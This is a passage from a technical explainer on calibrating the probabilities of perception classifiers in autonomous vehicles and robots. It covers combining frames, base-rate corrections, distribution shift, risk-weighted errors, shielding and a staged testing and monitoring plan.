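
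Scarbro and colleagues do not prove that their aircraft is safe. They calibrated the sets on images from random positions, but a shielded aircraft visits some positions more than others, so the coverage guarantee may not hold while it is moving. They also prove a limit on the risk for a shield that has perfect perception and never gets stuck. If each action may carry a risk of up to λ, the chance of an accident within n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. This limit is loose, since with λ = 0.1 and 30 steps it allows a 96% chance of an accident.

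In *Perceive With Confidence*, Mei, Dixit and colleagues solved the problem of changing positions for a four-legged robot crossing rooms full of chairs by calibrating on whole rooms instead of single images. In each of 400 simulated rooms, they found how much they had to enlarge the detected obstacles to cover the real ones from every sampled position. A guarantee covering 85% of new rooms required an enlargement of 0.75 metres. Averaging over positions instead gave an enlargement of only 0.05 metres, and the robot mistook obstacles for free space more often than the chosen limit at every level they tested. With the larger margin, it had no collisions in 100 new simulated rooms, though it reached its goal slightly less often. The guarantee still allows failure in 15% of rooms, and it applies only if the new rooms resemble the calibration rooms and nothing in them moves.

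Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, return to confusion rates for the same reason. How often the classifier mislabels a given state doesn't depend on how often the vehicle visits it. They allow for limited data by giving each rate a range. For example, suppose the controller's estimate of the chance that the road is clear is 40% to 60%. The classifier then reports "clear", which it does 70% to 90% of the time when the road is clear and 20% to 40% of the time when it isn't. The updated chance is between 54% and 87%. If the shield requires at least 60%, it stops the car from driving on because the low end is below that. Using the middle of each range would give 73% and let the car through.

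This approach improved safety over existing shields in four simulated tasks. The version with a proven guarantee was too slow for the largest task, and a faster version has no guarantee. Neither version is protected if fog or a new camera moves the confusion rates outside the ranges.

### Matching the repair to the fault

| What the tests show | Option to try first | Data needed | Sign that it has failed |
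| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probabilities too extreme, or too cautious, on both sides of one half | Temperature scaling | A modest calibration set | A group near the threshold is still on the wrong side |
| Probabilities for one class too low or too high throughout | Platt scaling, or vector scaling for several classes | The same, with enough cases of that class | The Brier score or total cost doesn't fall on the test set |
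| An irregular curve that never falls | Isotonic regression or a smoothed version | Many events near the threshold | Corrected probabilities of exactly 0 or 1 |
| Wrong probabilities, but only one fixed decision depends on them | Moving the threshold | The same as for recalibration | Two halves of the data give very different thresholds |
| Errors that differ by question or condition | A separate correction for each | A calibration set for each | The gain disappears on new cases |
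| High cost remaining after recalibration | Fine-tuning or another classifier | New training cases from the task | The grouping regret stays high |
| Fixed costs and a single yes/no decision | A cost-weighted yes/no network | Training cases with known outcomes | Too many pedestrians among the "no" answers |
| Only labels available | Measured confusion rates | Labelled cases of every class | Predicted and actual rates of correct stops differ |
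| Unreliable probabilities, but a safe fallback exists | Prediction sets with a shield | Calibration cases like those met in use, for each critical class | The system is often stuck, or the sets miss too many pedestrians |

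## Checking the probabilities in the running system

The tests and repairs described so far use single images from a fixed collection. At the crosswalk, the car's camera records the same object many times, and the controller acts on the classifier's combined outputs. Each action then affects what the camera records next. The probabilities the controller uses can therefore be badly wrong even if the classifier's probabilities are right for single test images.

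### Combining frames

Suppose the controller starts at even odds, and each of five frames gives "not a pedestrian" a probability of 0.8, although such reports are right only 70% of the time. If the frames' errors are independent, the odds of a pedestrian multiply:

$$\text{computed: } \left(\tfrac{0.2}{0.8}\right)^5 \approx 0.001, \qquad \text{real: } \left(\tfrac{0.3}{0.7}\right)^5 \approx 0.0145.$$

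The controller computes a 0.1% chance that the object is a pedestrian, but the real chance is about 1.4%. With the threshold at 0.99%, the car should wait for six frames, but it drives on after four, when the real chance is still 3.3%.

Recalibrating the single-frame probabilities removes this error, but it doesn't help if the frames are nearly identical. Suppose a calibrated classifier gives an object a probability of 0.9, and the controller multiplies the odds from five copies of the same picture. The odds become 9⁵ to 1, or 59,049 to 1, and the probability becomes 0.99998. The copies contain no new information, so the right answer is still 0.9. The drone in *Hierarchical Bayesian Noise Inference for Robust Real-time Probabilistic Object Classification* (2016) classified about 13 frames a second, so it could collect five nearly identical frames in less than 0.4 seconds.

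Multiplying in this way is standard practice. *Semantic Visual Simultaneous Localization and Mapping* (2025), a survey of how robots build labelled maps, describes the repeated Bayesian update as a foundational technique. *Multi-Object Tracking Consistently Improves Wildlife Inference* (2026) applies the update to tracked objects in video and states the assumption that the observations are independent given the true class.

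One remedy is to skip frames that add little. Using two similar neighbouring frames makes the result overconfident, so the method in *Efficient and accurate object detection with simultaneous classification and tracking* (2020) updates the probability only when a new view differs enough from the earlier ones. The engineer has to choose how much is enough. *FOCUS* (Xu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) keeps all the frames but gives less weight to correlated ones. Its robot patrols a warehouse and judges whether each object is still there, has gone, or has been replaced by a lookalike. The system also limits how far one frame can move the belief towards "changed", and pulls the belief slightly back towards its starting value between observations. In a simulated warehouse, it raised the F1 score for detecting replacements (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) from 0.20 to 0.84. The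 system also used a new model of the objects' appearance, so the handling of correlated frames may account for only part of the gain.

A simpler correction divides the combined log odds by 1 + (n − 1)r, where n is the number of frames and r is the correlation between their errors. The correction is exact if the frames' scores are normally distributed and every pair is equally correlated. If five frames each give a probability of 0.9 and r = 0.8, the divisor is 4.2, which lowers the combined probability from 0.99998 to 0.93.

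Calibrating a neural network's probabilities before combining them with other sensors is sensible but not sufficient. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, calls this step essential. In *Representation Before Weighting* (2026), recalibration cut the expected calibration error of two sources of object labels from 29.2% to 1.5% and from 43.3% to 0.7%, but combining them with weights based on calibration then scored 34.5, slightly below the 34.9 from plain averaging. According to the study, the result also depends on which classes each source recognises and how their errors relate.

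Combining observations can also make a system much safer than its classifier. In *Safer Than Perception*, Fränzle and Hein consider a car that checks 15 patches of road for a flat obstacle, which always covers six patches. On each patch, the classifier has a 20% false alarm rate and an 85% detection rate. If the car needs only one positive patch to report an obstacle, it raises a false alarm on 96.5% of clear roads. If it needs six, the rate falls to 6.1%, and the car still detects 83.4% of obstacles. This calculation assumes independent errors, which Fränzle and Hein don't expect in practice. If false alarms always occurred on all 15 patches at once, for example because of a shadow, the false alarm rate would be 20% however many positive patches the car needed.

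The engineer should therefore draw the reliability diagram for the combined belief as well as for single frames, counting each object once, at the moment the controller acts. Kılınç, Kleikamp and Viti (2026) follow this approach in *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty*. Their model combines successive observations of a car to predict whether it will change lanes, and they recalibrate the combined probabilities.

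### Base rates, and counting them twice

When an event is rare, engineers often balance the training data, for example by making half of the examples pedestrians. On a quiet road, perhaps 1% of objects are pedestrians. Suppose the classifier reports 0.9 for 45% of pedestrians and 5% of other objects. In a balanced test with 1,000 of each, 450 pedestrians and 50 other objects get that score, so 0.9 is correct. Among 10,000 objects on the quiet road, 45 of the 100 pedestrians and 495 of the 9,900 other objects get that score, so only 45 of the 540 objects scored 0.9, or 8.3%, are pedestrians.

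Elkan's adjustment gives the same answer through the odds. If π is the share of pedestrians, then

$$\text{odds in use} = \text{reported odds}\times\frac{\pi_{\text{use}}/(1-\pi_{\text{use}})}{\pi_{\text{train}}/(1-\pi_{\text{train}})} = 9\times\frac{1/99}{1} \approx 0.091,$$

which is a probability of 0.083. At k = 100, the car should stop with either figure. At k = 10, the threshold is 0.091, so the car should now drive on.

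The opposite mistake is to apply the base rate twice. Suppose the classifier already accounts for the quiet road and outputs 0.083. If the controller combines this with its own prior of 1% as if it were new evidence, the odds become 0.091 × 1/99 and the probability falls to 0.0009. With k = 100, the car then drives on when it should stop.

To avoid this, the controller has to remove the training base rate from each report before using it. Kılınç and colleagues do this in one version of their model, with what they call the scaled-likelihood trick. In the notation of the earlier belief update,

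$$b_{\text{new}}(s) \propto \frac{f(s\mid z)}{\pi_{\text{train}}(s)}\,\tilde b(s).$$

The update by Schäfers and colleagues does not divide by the base rates in the training data, so it is correct only if all the classes were equally common in training. Otherwise, it counts the base rate again with every frame. Suppose that pedestrians made up 10% of the training data, the estimated probability of a pedestrian starts at 0.1, and mud covers the lens. A calibrated classifier then outputs 0.1 for every frame because the images contain no information, and the estimate should stay at 0.1. Without the division, it falls to 0.012 after one frame and 0.0014 after two, which is low enough for the car to drive on.

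### Distribution shift

Elkan's adjustment assumes that only the mix of classes has changed, but in practice the images usually change too. The broadest evidence on realistic changes comes from Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* They trained 420 classifiers on eight tasks, including mammograms, chest X-rays, tissue samples, wildlife photographs and everyday objects. They tested each classifier on images from, for example, a different scanner, staining method, population or region. They combined five ways of training with ten ways of recalibrating, and measured ECE and the Brier score.

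Models built from a foundation model (a large network already trained on a broad collection of images) were better calibrated under shift than models trained from scratch, whatever the correction. Averaging the outputs of three models also consistently improved calibration. Among models without recalibration, those trained with both label smoothing and entropy regularisation (which penalises overly concentrated probabilities) did best. For models trained from scratch, this combination had the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks. Neither technique did as well alone. After recalibration, no training method was consistently better than the standard one.

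For single models, recalibration held up better under shift when the calibration data also included images unrelated to the task. The researchers used photographs of textures, even for the medical classifiers, and added about one for every ten ordinary calibration images. Plain temperature scaling with these extra images did at least as well as a more elaborate method designed for shifts. For averaged models, the extra images often made calibration worse, and the best approach was to apply temperature scaling to each model before averaging.

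Better calibration under shift often came with worse calibration on familiar images. An engineer who compares corrections only on familiar data may therefore reject the one that would work best in a new city. Hekler and colleagues likewise found that recalibrating one model on clean images worsened its calibration under severe corruption.

It makes sense to keep four sets of data for recalibration: ordinary cases for fitting the correction, a small set of unrelated images if there is only one model, ordinary cases for testing, and test cases from a camera, season or place that appears in none of the other sets. If the engineer uses the last set to choose between corrections, they need another one for the final check. The study doesn't show how well any of these methods work at a threshold as low as 0.0099, because ECE and the Brier score are poor measures of calibration at such small probabilities.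 In four of the eight tasks the mix of classes also changed, and an engineer who knew the new mix could correct for that part of the shift by adjusting the odds.

Calibration can also seem to improve when a model leaves most of the scene unlabelled. *Assessing Calibration and Conformal Coverage of SAR Perception Models under Sim-to-Real Shift* (Argüello Ron, Cruz Ulloa and colleagues) tested two models for search-and-rescue robots on simulated images and then on photographs of a real disaster arena. One model outlines objects and terrain, and leaves a pixel unlabelled if its confidence is too low. Its ECE fell from 0.448 in simulation to 0.035 on the photographs, and its accuracy rose from 54% to 98.5%. But it labelled only 1% of the pixels in the photographs, compared with 6% in simulation, and both scores covered only the labelled pixels. Among corrections fitted in simulation, temperature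 scaling multiplied this model's ECE on the photographs by 18, while isotonic regression cut the other model's by 82%.

### How the controller changes its own cases

A new controller can spoil a classifier's calibration even if the weather, camera and city stay the same. Suppose the classifier assigns a pedestrian probability of 0.004 to two kinds of object: distant ones, of which 0.2% are pedestrians, and close, half-hidden ones, of which 2% are. In drives recorded by cautious human drivers, 90% of these objects are distant. The overall pedestrian rate is 0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.38%, so 0.004 looks right. Now suppose a new controller drives faster and looks later, and so meets equal numbers of each kind. The rate rises to 1.1%, which is above the threshold, but the classifier still outputs 0.004 and the car drives on.

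Here, grouping loss has turned into miscalibration because the classifier was calibrated for only one mix of the two kinds of object, and the controller changed that mix. Scarbro and colleagues' shielded aircraft similarly changed the mix of cases by visiting some positions more than others. Changing the action threshold can also change the mix, so a recalibrated classifier with a new threshold needs another test with the controller running.

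The controller's actions also determine which outcomes people find out about. When a bank refuses a payment, it may never learn whether the payment was fraudulent. When a car stops early for a pedestrian, no collision occurs, so a log that counts only collisions omits the pedestrian. The log should record what each object turned out to be, and reviewers should check a random sample of the objects the car drove past as well as those it stopped for.

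### Predicting the chance of staying safe

A system can predict directly whether it will stay safe under its controller, instead of judging each object. In *How Safe Am I Given What I See?*, Mao, Sobolewski and Ruchkin (2023) tried this with two simulated systems that neural networks controlled from images: a racing car that had to stay on its track and a cart that had to keep a pole within 6 degrees of vertical. They used a second network to predict from the most recent images whether the system would be safe a given number of frames later, and compared safe/unsafe labels with recalibrated probabilities of being safe.

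These are the results for one of their racing-car predictors:

| Frames ahead | F1 score of the labels | Unsafe cases labelled safe | ECE before and after recalibration | Brier score before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 96.7 | 3.4% | 0.025, 0.003 | 0.033, 0.029 |
| 100 | 80.9 | 30.4% | 0.187, 0.013 | 0.201, 0.152 |
| 200 | 72.3 | 37.8% | 0.251, 0.018 | 0.269, 0.195 |

Mao and colleagues conclude that over long horizons, a well-calibrated chance of safety is easier to predict than a correct label. The ECE figures support this, but a low ECE is an easier target, since a constant forecast of the base rate would achieve it. The Brier scores better indicate what the controller gains. The researchers balanced their test data between safe and unsafe cases, so a constant forecast of 0.5 would score 0.25. At 200 frames, the raw probabilities scored worse than that and the recalibrated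 ones scored better. Even after recalibration, the score was almost seven times as high at 200 frames as at 20, because recent images contain little information about the distant future.

Because of the balancing, these probabilities would also need a base-rate correction in use. If the car were unsafe in only 1% of cases, a reported 0.9 chance of safety would correspond to a corrected chance of about 0.999, and a controller that used 0.9 would intervene far too often.

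A controller's actions change the cases it faces. In the same study, Mao and colleagues trained some predictors on data from a single controller and others on data from several controllers, with the controllers' actions as an additional input. Among predictors that predicted the verdict directly from images, the two versions had similar F1 scores. Recording the actions may therefore let an engineer reuse a predictor when the controller changes, at least in simple simulations.

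In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) tested predictors on a small physical car as well as in simulation. For one predictor on the car, the F1 score fell from 89.0 at 30 frames to 77.2 at 90. Recalibration reduced the ECE at 90 frames from 0.280 to 0.075, which was still higher than in most of the simulations. Some of the study's other figures can't be right as printed. One cart-pole predictor is listed with an ECE of 0.74 and a Brier score of 0.19, but on the same predictions the Brier score can't be lower than the square of the ECE, which is 0.55.

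Some of the predictors first forecast future images and then judged whether those images were safe. The forecasts looked different from real images, which created a distribution shift inside the system. On 500 strongly distorted racing-car forecasts, the network that judged safety labelled 53% of the unsafe cases as safe, compared with 0.4% on normal images. Adjusting the network to give consistent answers across altered copies of each image reduced the 53% to 7% without new labels.

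### What the bounds on calibration error cover

Both studies also put an upper limit on the calibration error, using the ranking idea behind conformal prediction sets. For the racing car in the 2023 study, the steps were:

1. Sort the validation cases by predicted chance of safety and divide them into ten groups of equal size.
2. From each group, draw 1,000 cases at random with replacement, and measure the gap between the average prediction and the share that were safe.
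3. Repeat this 200 times and take the 191st smallest gap as the group's limit.

If a group has an error limit of 0.05, a prediction of 0.8 in that group becomes a range from 0.75 to 0.85. In the 2023 study, the target was for the measured error to fall within the limit in 95% of tests. It did so in 97.7% of tests for the racing car and 95.9% for the cart-pole. The average limit was 0.092 for the racing car and 0.041 for the cart-pole.

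As with prediction sets, the guarantee holds on average, not in each particular situation. It requires independent cases, which Mao and colleagues take from separate runs, and consecutive frames of one drive would not qualify. Strictly, it covers further samples from the same stored groups and applies to the road only as far as the road resembles the stored data. The limits are also too wide for the crosswalk, where 0.092 is nine times the action threshold. They would be more useful to a controller that hands over to a backup when the chance of staying safe falls below 0.8.

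### Weighting errors by what they can cause

So far, we have treated every missed pedestrian as equally harmful. In a running system, the harm depends on when the miss happens. If the car misses a pedestrian 50 metres away, later frames can correct the error. If it misses one at the last point where it could still stop, the next detection may come too late. If the car is already too close to stop, detecting the pedestrian no longer prevents the collision.

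Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, calculate these differences with the controller in the loop. For each state s and each possible perception error ε, they estimate the future cost ρ(s, ε) if the controller acts on that error and then carries on as usual. The importance of correct perception in that state is

$$w(s) = \max_{\varepsilon}\rho(s,\varepsilon) - \rho(s,0),$$

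the extra cost of the worst error compared with no error. A state where an accident is certain either way gets a weight of zero, however dangerous it is.

They used these weights to train a network that detects other aircraft in camera images. The highest weights were for states with just enough time to avoid a collision. They then simulated 1,000 encounters, all of which would have ended in a near collision if neither aircraft had changed course. Generating more training images for the high-weight states reduced near collisions by 33% compared with a standard network. Adding the estimated risk to the training loss as well brought the reduction to 37%.

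An engineer can use the same weights to compare classifiers. In this invented example, two classifiers each miss 40 pedestrians:

| Pedestrian's position | Extra harm per miss | Misses by classifier C | Misses by classifier D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Far away, with time for more frames | 1 | 30 | 10 |
| At the last point where the car can stop | 100 | 5 | 20 |
| Too close to stop | 0 | 5 | 10 |
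| Weighted total | | 530 | 2,010 |

D's misses do almost four times as much harm as C's. The weights depend on the controller, so better brakes or a lower speed would change them.

Corso and colleagues assume that perception has no memory, which excludes controllers that combine frames. For those controllers, the engineer can insert errors into simulated drives and count the consequences. Corso and colleagues also gave no weight to false alarms, because these didn't affect the risk of collision in their system. But a car that stops needlessly in fast traffic can cause a collision. They also say that systems designed this way need further testing before deployment.

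### A test sequence

An engineer can test for these problems in four stages, each of which exposes the public to more risk than the one before:

| Stage | What to log | What should stop deployment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded data | Single-frame probabilities, the combined belief, the action it would lead to, what the object was, conditions, and the share of the scene with a label | A group that the car would drive past contains pedestrians at a rate above the action threshold, in any important condition |
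| Simulation with the controller active | All of the above, plus position, speed, actions taken, predicted risk and outcome | Collisions clearly exceed the predicted number, or errors cluster where the car can only just stop |
| Supervised use | All of the above, plus every intervention, what the car would have done without it, and whether the supervisor was watching | The car would have hit someone whom it had time to avoid |
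| Monitoring | Counts in each probability group, audited outcomes, the mix of objects, and changes to hardware or software | The audited rate in a drive-past group may have reached the threshold, or the share of the scene with a label drops sharply |

The engineer should run the complete software, including the tracker and the belief update, on recorded data and calculate error bars by resampling whole drives. When Argüello Ron and colleagues resampled whole images instead of small patches, their intervals became about three times as wide, and a rise in one model's ECE from simulation to reality was no longer clear. Labelling takes time but can be manageable, as Mao and colleagues labelled more than 10,000 images for the physical car in 5 to 10 hours.

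Simulation shows how the controller's actions change the cases it meets. The engineer can add up the collision risks that the controller predicted and compare the total with the number of simulated collisions. If the predictions add up to 2 collisions and the simulation has 8, chance is an unlikely explanation, because a count that high would occur only about once in 900 such tests if the predictions were right. The scenarios should include mud on the lens and, as in the Tempe crash, a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk and a classifier that keeps changing its label. Simulated images can't establish that the probabilities are right for real ones, so the test on recorded data is still necessary.

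In supervised use, a person can take over before an error causes harm. There will usually be too little data to verify a rare collision rate, so the engineer should investigate each serious intervention rather than wait for a clear statistical pattern. The log also has to record what the supervisor was doing, because a supervisor can fail to intervene, as in the Tempe crash, where the safety driver was not watching the road.

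The engineer should set the monitoring limits in advance. B's lowest group has a reported probability of 0.00127, so the engineer expects about 13 pedestrians among 10,000 independent objects from this group. If an audit finds 26 or more, something has probably changed, because chance alone would produce that many in fewer than 1 in 1,000 audits. A count of 26 is a rate of only 0.26%, below the action threshold of 0.99%, so there would be time to investigate. At 83, the engineer could no longer rule out, with 95% confidence, a true rate above the threshold. The car should then stop for these objects, or hand them to an operator, until someone has found and fixed the cause.

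Frequent checks need a low chance of a false alarm per check. If that chance is 5%, a weekly check has a 93% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a year. At 0.1% per check, this falls to about 5%. A retrained classifier, a new camera, a different threshold or a new city changes either the probabilities or the cases, so the engineer has to start again with recorded data from the new set-up.
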